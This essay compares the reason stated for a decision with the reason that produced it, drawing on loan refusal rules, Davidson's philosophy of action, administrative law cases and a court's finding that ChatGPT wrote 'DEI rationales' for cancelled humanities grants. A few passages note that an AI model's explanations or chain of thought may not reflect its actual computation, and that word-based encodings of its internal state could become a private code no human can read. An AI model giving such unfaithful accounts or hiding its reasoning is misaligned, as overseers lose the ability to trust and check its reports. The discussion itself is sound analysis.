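# When the reason-giver is not the decider: stated reasons and actual decisions in government, people and machines

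## What it means for the reason-giver and the decider to differ

A stated reason is the reason someone gives other people for a decision. Courts, government agencies, banks and employers routinely give such reasons, often because the law requires it. Recipients use them to decide whether to appeal, or what to change before they apply again. In doing so, they assume that the stated reason is related to how the decision was made.

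The stated reason for a decision often comes from someone or something that did not make it. For example, an official may make a decision and have an assistant draft the memo explaining it, or a computer model may score an application while a different program writes the letter giving the reasons. The *decider* is the person, body or process that determined the outcome, and the *reason-giver* is the one that produces the stated reason. The *operative reason* is the consideration or factor the decision was actually based on. When an honest person thinks through a decision and then reports why she made it, she is both decider and reason-giver, and her stated reason should match the operative one. When the roles are separate, nothing in the arrangement itself ensures that the two reasons match.

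### An invented lender

Suppose a lender decides on loans by formula:

score = 2 × (income band) + (years at current address) − 4 if the lender has flagged the applicant's district

The lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. One applicant gets 6 points for being in income band 3 and 4 for having spent four years at her address, but loses 4 because she lives in a flagged district. Her total is 6, so the lender refuses her.

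A separate program, with no access to the formula, writes her letter. Suppose it could write that she was refused because her income is too low (letter A) or because of a late payment (letter B). The formula has no term for late payments, so a late payment cannot have affected her score. Letter B is wrong about the decision even if she did once pay a bill late.

Letter A is the harder case because it states one real factor and leaves out another. Income enters the formula with double weight, but the letter doesn't mention the district flag, so an applicant who reads it will think about her salary and not about where she lives. To settle whether the stated reason is true, false or something in between, we have to test the letter against the formula.

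Real refusals look much like these. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample refusal forms, and the checklist in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* has boxes for insufficient income, length of residence and delinquent credit obligations. Ticking the nearest box is not enough. A lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it counted. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system must also include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even one that might look odd to the applicant. Letter B would break these rules. Letter A meets the requirement about scored factors, but its omission of the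 flag would break the rules if the flag was a principal reason. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

### Explaining a decision and defending it

The question "Why did you refuse her?" is ambiguous. It may ask for an *explanation* of what produced the decision, whether or not the decision was right. Or it may ask for a *justification*, an account of why the decision is right or permitted, whatever led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which may be a good reason for it but wasn't her reason. A press release about obesity would help justify the tax but wouldn't explain why she introduced it.

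The same sentence can serve either purpose, so it can be hard to tell what has gone wrong with it. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) adapts a well-known psychology experiment and imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. When asked why, each says that pair was the brightest.

- Sylvia believed that it was the brightest and chose it for that reason. Her belief is false, but her explanation is correct.
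- Roberto chose it because of its position, has no idea that he did, and sincerely reports brightness.
- Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request for a justification, and brightness is the kind of thing that makes stockings worth choosing. Her answer fails too, since the pairs are identical, but it fails as a defence of the choice. She was never trying to give its history.

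Roberto's answer is a *confabulation*: a sincere but ungrounded account, which the speaker gives without awareness that it is ungrounded. It isn't a lie, since he believes it. Nor does it have to be false. Bortolotti prefers a definition that turns on missing grounds because someone who lacks the relevant evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. (The definition also turns on sincerity, so it fits a letter-writing program only by analogy.)

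*Rationalization* means constructing a reason that makes a decision already reached look sensible. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as rational action in reverse. A person acting rationally shoots a man because she believes he threatens her life and she wants to live. A person rationalizing shoots him first, then concludes from having done so that he was a threat. *When Rituals Fail* recounts that in its early use in psychoanalysis, the word meant a subconscious defence that covers unacceptable impulses with respectable motives. It still suggests self-protection, but the definition given here does not assume that motive.

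Cushman argues that making up reasons after acting is useful on average. An infant crawls to a ledge, pulls back by instinct, and then comes to believe that heights are dangerous. The belief is true and worth having, but it doesn't explain why the infant pulled back, because it came afterwards. So a made-up reason can be useful, and even true about the world, and still be false about the decision.

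A *post hoc reason* is one that someone first gives after the decision, whether or not it is accurate. A person who waits a week and then correctly explains her decision for the first time has given a post hoc reason without rationalizing.

A *pretext*, by contrast, is a stated reason that someone knowingly offers in place of the operative one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to put a citizenship question back on the census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to the record, he had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question and saw his own task as finding "the best rationale". The director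 first approached two offices that had no responsibility for the Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division expressed interest only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney General.

The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the voting rights reason, the only one the Secretary gave, "seems to have been contrived". It distinguished this from ordinary mixed motives. An agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, and a court may not reject the stated ones just because the others exist. Justice Thomas, who dissented from this part of the ruling, thought the evidence fell far short of showing a pretext.

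The policy director was not covering up the Secretary's reason, because he didn't know it. A stated reason can be a pretext because of what someone other than its drafter knows. Likewise, letter A is a pretext if the lender's managers know about the district flag and are content for the letters to mention only income. If nobody at the lender has noticed what the program leaves out, the letter is merely a bad explanation.

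### Faithful and plausible

Sincerity and intent are awkward to look for in software, and researchers who study AI models mostly use two other terms, which apply to a stated reason whoever or whatever produced it. A reason is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the decision, and *plausible* if it convinces its audience, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on earlier definitions to argue that researchers should keep the two apart when evaluating explanations of AI models.

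One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is very close to the lender's letter program. Developers attach a "generator" to a model and train it on written explanations so that it learns to produce similar ones. The training favours explanations that read well but does nothing to tie them to how the model reaches its predictions, so there is no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the same warning and adds another quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users do what they are trying to do.

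The judge cannot tell from close reading which kind of explanation they have. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In the case of Letter B, for example, lenders do refuse people over late payments, and the applicant has no way to see that this lender doesn't.

The opposite failure is also possible, where a text preserves the information but convinces nobody. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems that put a model's *activation* (a list of numbers representing its internal state at one point in its computation) into words, from which another component reconstructs the numbers. In principle, the words could become a private code that this component can decode but no human can read.

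Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process behind a decision, so it always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. A yes-or-no standard works badly for cases like Letter A, which includes one real factor and omits another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes earlier frameworks, including Jacovi and Goldberg's, for leaving the practical details of measuring faithfulness too vague.

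### Three families of cases

In the oldest family of cases, which includes the census case, a minister, board or agency head decides, and assistants, lawyers or, more recently, chatbots write the reasons issued under the institution's name.

In another family of cases, a person explains her own choice but may be unaware of some of its causes. Bortolotti describes a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he presented more confidently and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya had performed just as well and had just as much experience.

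The newest family consists of AI models whose outputs come with an explanation, written either by a separate program or by the same model as additional text. The invented lender belongs here, as does the system in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), where one method estimates how much each input contributed to a clinical prediction and a language model then turns those estimates into prose. Either step can introduce an error into the explanation.

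### Four ways the roles come apart

Sometimes one person or system decides and another gives the reason. The policy director at the Commerce Department was a reason-giver of this kind, and so is the lender's letter program. How accurate the reason-giver can be depends on what information the decider passes on.

The reason-giver and the decider can be the same person at different times. A loan officer who refuses someone in March and writes up the reasons in June, after a complaint, remembers the decision less well and has a new motive to look careful. It can also be unclear when the decision happened. The Secretary of Commerce officially decided in March 2018, three months after the Justice Department's formal request supplied his stated reason, but the trial court found that he had made up his mind well before the request arrived.

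**Different parts of one mind or model.** One process in Roberto responded to the position of the stockings, and a different one composed his answer about brightness. Cushman stresses that habit, instinct and social norms steer behaviour alongside reasoning, though a person may attribute all of it to reasoning. Similarly, many language models write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning text that precedes the answer, but this text may not be the working that produced the answer.

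**A group with no single decider.** Three loan officers vote on an application. One votes to refuse because of the applicant's income, another votes to refuse because of the short time at the address, and the third votes to approve. The committee refuses the application by two votes to one, but neither reason had a majority. Even a clerk who sat through the whole meeting and wants only to be accurate has no single reason to report as the committee's, and more access would not give her one.

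Each of these separations removes the ordinary ground for believing a stated reason. People usually assume that a decider knows why she decided, so they have only her honesty to doubt. A separate reason-giver, whether a person or a program, also needs some way of getting the facts about the decision. A spokeswoman who was in the room has those facts and can report exactly why the minister acted. Uniting the roles doesn't guarantee a true reason, since deciders can lie about their own decisions.

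When a loan application comes through a third party, the CFPB commentary on US lending rules allows the third party to send the refusal notice. The lender avoids liability for the third party's violations only if it supplied the necessary information accurately and on time and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent such violations.

Without such a route, other kinds of success are weak evidence that a stated reason is the actual one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model can predict people's choices correctly and give a convincing rationale for each, but neither shows that the rationale tracks what produced the choice. The lender's letter program could likewise guess every refusal correctly and write "income too low" each time because that reason is common in refusal letters. It would often name a factor that was in the formula,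 as it did in letter A, and the applicant could not tell whether the reason was a guess or was based on knowledge of the decision.

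## Having a reason and acting on it

People usually have more reasons for a decision than they act on, so it is easy to name the wrong one. Suppose a loan officer refuses a man with a low income. She noticed his income and believes, sensibly, that a low income is grounds for refusal. But she also recognized his surname, and she refused him because his family once sued hers. Her assistant reads the file and records the reason for refusal as "insufficient income". The officer had that reason, and it was a good one, but she didn't act on it.

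Philosophers distinguish three roles that reasons play here. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action, as the low income counts in favour of refusing. A *motivating reason* is one that someone acts on, in this case the lawsuit. An *explanatory reason* helps explain why the action happened. Suppose the officer had slept badly and would have let the grudge go if she had been rested. Her tiredness helps explain the refusal, but it doesn't count in favour of refusing him, and she didn't treat it as if it did.

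One fact can play several roles. If the officer had refused the man because of his low income, that income would have favoured the refusal, motivated it and explained it. Reasons can also conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. A careful decider will therefore have several considerations on both sides in mind, and a complete list of them wouldn't show which one settled the matter.

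A person's operative reason is usually her motivating reason. Roberto, the shopper who picked stockings by their position without realising it, is an exception. Position explains his choice, but he never saw it as counting in favour of the stockings he picked.

### Davidson's argument

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, gives the best-known account of what separates the reason someone acts on from the other reasons they have. It is the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson uses "rationalization" to mean explaining an action by the agent's reason, not making excuses for it afterwards.

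To have a reason for an action, he argues, a person needs a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is deliberately broad and covers desires, duties, principles, passing fancies, and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint in a man who never thinks it worth doing. The loan officer has two reasons to refuse this man. She wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing him would avoid one. She also wants to get back at his family and believes that refusing him would do that.

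Davidson adds that a reason explains an action only under a description. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Wanting to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but it isn't his reason for alerting the prowler. So his first condition, C1, requires the agent to believe that the action, under the given description, has the property she favours.

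The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a pair of this kind.
2. She can have such a pair, and do what it favours, and still not have done it for that reason.
3. So something more than having the pair must distinguish the reason she acted on from reasons she merely had.
4. Causation marks that difference, and nobody has found a satisfactory alternative.
5. So the reason she acted on caused her action.

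The second premise is hard to deny. Davidson's sentence is "He exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it". All of that could be true of a man who went to the gym only to see his friends. The puzzle is what would turn the first "and" into "because". Davidson's answer, C2, is: "A primary reason for an action is its cause." ("Primary reason" is his name for the pair.)

The fourth premise is riskier. Davidson's main target was A. I. Melden, who thought we make an action intelligible by seeing it in its setting. Suppose a driver nearing a turn knows he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, and he raises his arm. Davidson points out that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but doesn't show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to someone. This objection rules out only one rival account, however. *Anscombe's and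 von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann 2022) stresses that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better account of the "because" would defeat it.

Many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning that consensus, and in much of his paper he replies to it. One objection was that causes involve laws, whereas "she did it because he threatened her" doesn't imply that she would do the same next time. Davidson replied that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it needn't mention rocks or windows. Likewise, the laws behind human action might be neurological and never mention reasons.

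Another objection was that people know their own reasons without evidence, which isn't how anyone learns about causes. Davidson agrees that they usually need no evidence, but denies that they are always right. In his example, someone poisons Charles with two motives, to spare him pain and to be rid of him. The poisoner can be mistaken about which of the two he acted on, particularly when only one of them is pleasant to admit. (How often people make this kind of mistake is a question for experiments.)

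### The lawyer and the tarot cards

The same problem arises for beliefs. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. Bondy and Carter give an easy case in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. Sam saw a reliable forecast of a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts. She believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure of it. She has a good reason for her belief but doesn't hold it for that reason.

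Sam doesn't accept the forecast as a reason, and it has no effect on her. In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a case in which someone accepts a reason but it has no effect on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets it out in full. A lawyer's client has evidently committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards. A reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, so he goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He sees that the argument is sound. But like everyone else he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and his faith in the cards overcomes that wish when the argument alone never could.

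Lehrer thought that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge, so the lawyer's belief must rest on it. Alvin Goldman disagreed. He wrote that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent only because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows it, or even that his belief is justified. Anyone who thinks that basing is causal would naturally agree.

Marshall Swain tried to keep both a causal theory and Lehrer's verdict. On his account, a reason that didn't cause a belief can still count if it *would* have caused it in the absence of the actual cause. If the lawyer would still believe in his client's innocence without the cards, then his wish for a single killer can't have been strong enough to stop him, and the argument would have produced the belief. Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She could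 have worked out the length from the period instead, so Swain's account seems to make the period one of her reasons for believing the length, which reverses her actual reasoning.

Bondy and Carter defend the lawyer more directly. The lawyer believes the premises, believes the conclusion, and believes that his belief in the premises is a good reason for his belief in the conclusion. They think this is enough for an inference, and that an inference is enough for one belief to be based on another. In their simpler case, scientists have tampered with a lawyer's brain so that evidence about her client's guilt has no effect on what she believes. She reasons through the evidence skilfully, sees that it is good, and would let it affect her belief if she could. They think her belief is still based on the evidence. They don't claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn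 a different card.

People can endorse a reason too easily for endorsement alone to make it the basis of a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and he accepts this. Bondy and Carter's condition, as they state it, seems to imply that Ezekiel's belief that it is Tuesday then rests on his belief in God, which would be odd.

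Neither side disputes what keeps the lawyer's belief in place. If someone refuted the argument, he would go on believing; if someone discredited the cards, he would stop. Suppose he recites the argument in court. "This evidence proves my client innocent" would be true. "This evidence is what convinced me" would be false, even if Bondy and Carter are right that his belief is justified. (Some philosophers go further and hold that the origins of a belief don't matter to its justification at all.)

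### The right cause by the wrong route

Causation isn't enough either, as Davidson later showed with an example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

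The causal chain can also go wrong outside the agent. In a case Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the plan in the agent's reasoning, from trigger to bullet to wound. That might deal with the pig case, but it doesn't help with the climber, because something has gone wrong between his thoughts and his hand. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause actions "in the right way" and despaired of spelling out what that way is. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends this pessimism, and *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that no general criterion is needed.

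Philosophers who work on belief have been more hopeful. Alvin Plantinga imagines someone who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his reason for it. Kevin McCain would count only direct causes as reasons, which excludes the belief about Sylvia. But this has the awkward result that if Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, her second belief no longer rests on the evidence. John Turri proposes instead that a belief is based on a reason when the way the reason causes it displays one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. This also excludes the belief about Sylvia, because spilling tea is not a cognitive trait.

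A *counterfactual test* changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. Such a test can find a cause of a decision that was not the decider's reason for it. Suppose a loan officer reads a low income figure, is reminded of her own debts, gets flustered and clicks "refuse" when she meant to click "approve". A higher income figure would have prevented the refusal, so the test correctly identifies income as a cause. But a letter telling the applicant that the officer judged his income too low would be wrong, because she made no such judgment.

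### Two reasons, each of them enough

Counterfactual tests can also miss a real cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at its corners and a fifth in the middle. The corner legs alone would hold it up, and so would the middle leg. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are present and each is sufficient for the effect.

The invented lender's formula, with its pass mark of 8, can produce it. Suppose an applicant is in income band 2 (4 points), has been at her address for three years (3 points) and lives in a flagged district (minus 4). She scores 3. Without the flag she would score 7, and the lender would still refuse her. If she were in band 4 (8 points) but still in the flagged district, she would also score 7. Someone who changed one factor at a time might conclude that neither mattered, but changing both gives her 11 points and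 a loan.

A human decider may also have a second reason that she would have acted on if the first had been absent. An officer might check the district first, find a flag, and refuse without reading further, when the income listed further down is so low that she would have refused for that reason too. Removing the flag wouldn't change her decision, because she would then read on and refuse because of the income, and raising the income wouldn't change it either. The formula gave the same results, but there both factors lowered the score, whereas this officer never saw the income. Davidson discusses a similar case in connection with free action, in which a man does something because he chose to, though some other cause would have made him do it if he hadn't. Knowing what the officer would have done in other circumstances is therefore not enough to tell which reason she acted on. Someone has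 to know how she went through the form.

### Giving a reason as interpretation

Kietzmann thinks that two of Davidson's opponents had a better account of the "because", and that their accounts fit together. The first is G. E. M. Anscombe, who held in *Intention* (1957) that people have *practical knowledge* of what they are doing and why, which they don't get by watching themselves or by inference. Kietzmann concludes that the reason someone acts on, unlike the reasons she merely has, is the one that figures in this knowledge.

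Davidson doubted that people always know what they are doing when they act intentionally. In his example, a man presses hard on a page, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but is not confident that he is succeeding. If he is succeeding, he is making the copies intentionally, though he doesn't know that he is making them. Kietzmann answers that this is a marginal case, since someone making copies can normally check and try again.

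Self-deception is a more serious difficulty. Kietzmann describes Adrian, who gives money to a friend in trouble and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her. In fact, he does it because he wants to appear generous, to himself as much as to anyone. The reason in his practical knowledge isn't the one he acted on.

Kietzmann turns to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who argued that the effective reason is the one that lets us best understand the action. Normally we find it by asking the agent. But people who know Adrian may see that another explanation fits better with his character and the rest of his life, and they can then reasonably contradict him. Von Wright denied that a hidden causal link makes their explanation true. If they persuade Adrian, he connects his action with his motives in a new way rather than discovering a cause. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own account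 of how we interpret other people relies on finding the best fit in much the same way, so the appeal to causes adds nothing to it.

Causalists can accept nearly all of this. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes an action and places it in a pattern, but points out that we often redescribe things by their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. He can also explain Adrian's case as one in which one part of a divided mind supplies a motive that merely makes sense of the gift, and another part supplies the motive that caused it. George Wilson, in a related proposal, analyses acting intentionally as doing one thing *in order to* do another. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* suggests that Davidson would see this as an early stage of his own theory and would then analyse "in order to" in causal terms.

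The causalist has the stronger argument in the case of the loan officer. Refusing a man because of his low income fits her training, her job and probably her picture of herself. To anyone who hasn't heard about the lawsuit, that explanation fits better than the true one. Von Wright could reply that the best interpretation takes in the lawsuit as well. But then both explanations fit, and the natural way to choose between them is to ask which motive moved her. The interpretive view is even less help with the lender's formula, because a formula has no understanding of itself to consult.

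Even on the interpretive view, the assistant who wrote "insufficient income" has not done enough. He may have checked that the income was low, that the lender's policy treats low income as grounds for refusal, and that the officer wrote approvingly of the policy in her notes. This supports the claim that she had the reason, but it doesn't show that she acted on it. He would have learned more about why she refused if he had found that she approved three other people with the same income that week.

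## Who the decider is when an institution acts

The loan officer refused the man whose family had sued her, and only her reason was in doubt. In a government department, it can also be unclear who made the decision, such as when a clerk summarizes the file, a lawyer drafts the order, a deputy hears the arguments and a minister signs.

Statutes usually name the official who may decide, such as "the Secretary" or "the Chairperson", but that official's judgment may not determine the outcome. If he signs whatever his staff put in front of him, the staff really decide, and the reasons issued under his name are reasons he never had. Courts have had to work out how much of the thinking the named official must do himself, and how to tell whether he did.

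### The one who decides must hear

The best-known American answers come from a long dispute over stockyard fees. The Packers and Stockyards Act let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for agents who sold livestock, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933 Secretary Henry Wallace signed an order setting rates at Kansas City. An examiner had taken the evidence and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument and had relied on conversations with his staff.

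In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that this, if true, made the order invalid. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Wallace could have assistants collect, sift and analyse the evidence, and he didn't have to sit through the testimony himself. But whoever made the findings had to weigh the evidence, so the department couldn't have one official consider the case and another, who hadn't considered it, decide it.

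Back in the trial court, Wallace testified that he had dipped into the record of more than 10,000 pages to get its drift, read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and talked to his staff. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, Hughes found a different fault. The officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, which Wallace signed with a few changes to the rates, and the agents never had a chance to see them and reply. The Court struck down the order, but Hughes remarked that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

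The dispute came back in 1941, after Wallace had set the rates again. The agents' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he studied the record and what he discussed with subordinates. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have had to answer. Litigants can't question a judge about how she reached her judgment, and Frankfurter thought an official making a similar decision deserved the same protection.

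So the official has a duty to consider the evidence, but his opponents usually can't ask him whether he did. The 1941 rule limits only how they may prove a breach. Documents may still reveal one, and *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows questioning after a strong showing of bad faith. In practice, though, if a secretary reads none of the evidence and leaves no record of that failure, his opponents will usually be unable to prove it.

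There is a practical case for Frankfurter's rule. If every signature exposed the signer to cross-examination, senior officials would spend much of their time in court. They would also be putting together their accounts long after the event, with an interest in showing that they had been careful.

### Ministers who have to read

Australian courts have been more willing to ask whether a minister did the thinking himself. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), developers challenged a minister's ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women had told him that the area was sacred to them. Some of their reasons were secret from men, so they submitted these in sealed envelopes, and a woman on his staff read them for him. A statute required the minister to "consider" the representations he received, and the Federal Court of Australia held that he had not done so.

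The law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) quotes two of the judges in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but he could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who had only a summary would be considering "someone else's view of them". Her standard is stricter, because it leaves little room even for a neutral digest. It also reflects the fact that whoever writes a digest has already judged what is safe to leave out.

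*Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) shows how a court can apply this duty without cross-examining anyone. A minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The papers were more than 700 pages long, and he had at most 43 minutes between receiving them and signing, or less than four seconds a page. He gave no evidence about how he had used the time. The court inferred that he could not have engaged with the two cases as the law required.

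The time spent on the papers can show that someone read too little only in extreme cases, and it can't show that a minister who kept them for a week weighed them. Pasquale thinks requiring a minister to read all 700 pages would be too much, but insists that the minister must consider the core arguments himself. If there are too many cases for that, Pasquale says, the country needs more ministers, or Parliament should let other officials decide.

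Pasquale contrasts this with American law, which emphasizes explanation. A US agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action", and he suggests that the word "articulate" implies thought. That seems to read too much into the word, since a ghostwriter can articulate a satisfactory explanation of a decision his employer never thought about, though nobody else can consider the evidence for him.

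### A letter with no decision behind it

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the question was whether anyone had made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. An officer keyed some details into a template system, which generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. Pintarich paid it, but the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

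Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so there was no decision to waive anything.

Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that automated systems increasingly produce outcomes without a human first reaching a conclusion. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to adapt. Pintarich had acted on a letter from the right office, under the right name, and had no way to discover that no one had reached a conclusion before it was sent. Taken strictly, the majority's test could also mean that a fully automated refusal isn't a decision, which might leave the person refused with nothing to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

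### Reasons copied from one side

A judge can also sign reasons that someone else wrote. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), the trial judge had found the hospital and several staff liable for brain damage a baby suffered at birth, and awarded about C$4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written submissions.

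An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It thought judges would do better to write in their own words. Even so, it presumed that judges do their job with integrity, and it put the burden on the challenger to show that a reasonable person would conclude that this judge had not put his mind to the issues and decided them independently. The copying alone didn't show that. The judge had rejected some of the family's claims, so he had evidently not just handed the case to their lawyers. (The Supreme Court then found errors in most of the liability findings anyway, and upheld only the one against the doctor who had failed to get the mother's informed consent.)

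The borrowed text proves who wrote the reasons, but it is much weaker evidence of who decided, because a judge may copy a passage he has considered and agrees with. The judge's departures from the draft were better evidence, because they showed that he had at least read it.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Its chair awards the grants, with advice from a council of private citizens. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees learned that the agency had ended their grants, worth over $100 million in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and others sued. Judge Colleen McMahon decided the case on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the grants came to be terminated.

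In January 2025 the new president ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration.

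Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". For each grant that NEH staff had marked "N/A", he then gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know what ChatGPT took it to mean. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

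Some of the answers were very odd. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on the history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, then restated the description and added the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It counted old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra because they were "valuable cultural heritage".

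Fox copied these explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in spreadsheets that went to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written the explanations. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

He did try to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that if a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

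The termination notices went out over the next few days. DOGE staff drafted them, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom, and sent them from email addresses outside NEH.

### Who decided, who wrote and who signed

Judge McMahon concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh were the deciders and that McDonald's name was "a fig leaf". The government had argued that McDonald made the decisions and DOGE only advised him, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". But Fox had drawn up the list of grants to cancel. Days before the notices went out, Fox told McDonald that DOGE would carry out its plans that week and would prefer him to "remain on our side". McDonald had called the decision DOGE's in his own email, and he could not explain why some grants had survived, such as one for encyclopedia entries on Revolutionary-era Virginia.

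Most of these details come from the kind of questioning Frankfurter disliked. Lawyers took sworn testimony from McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh about how they had reached their conclusions. The results partly support Frankfurter's doubts about asking officials, because McDonald's own statement, given after the event, was the least reliable evidence of who decided. The emails written at the time were much better evidence. But without the questioning, outsiders would not have known that McDonald's recommendation had been rejected, or how Fox had used ChatGPT.

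McDonald was the signatory in name only, since he didn't type the signature himself. He had no power to change the list, but he looked at it, disagreed with parts of it and said so. He is therefore a poor example of a *rubber stamp*, meaning someone who formally approves a decision or text without considering it independently.

ChatGPT wrote the "DEI rationales", and their role is harder to determine. The yes or no at the start of each answer helped Fox sort the grants, so ChatGPT had some influence on the list. The explanation that followed was at most a reason for the yes or no. It did not report why Fox wanted a grant cancelled, and ChatGPT had only a short description and his question to work from.

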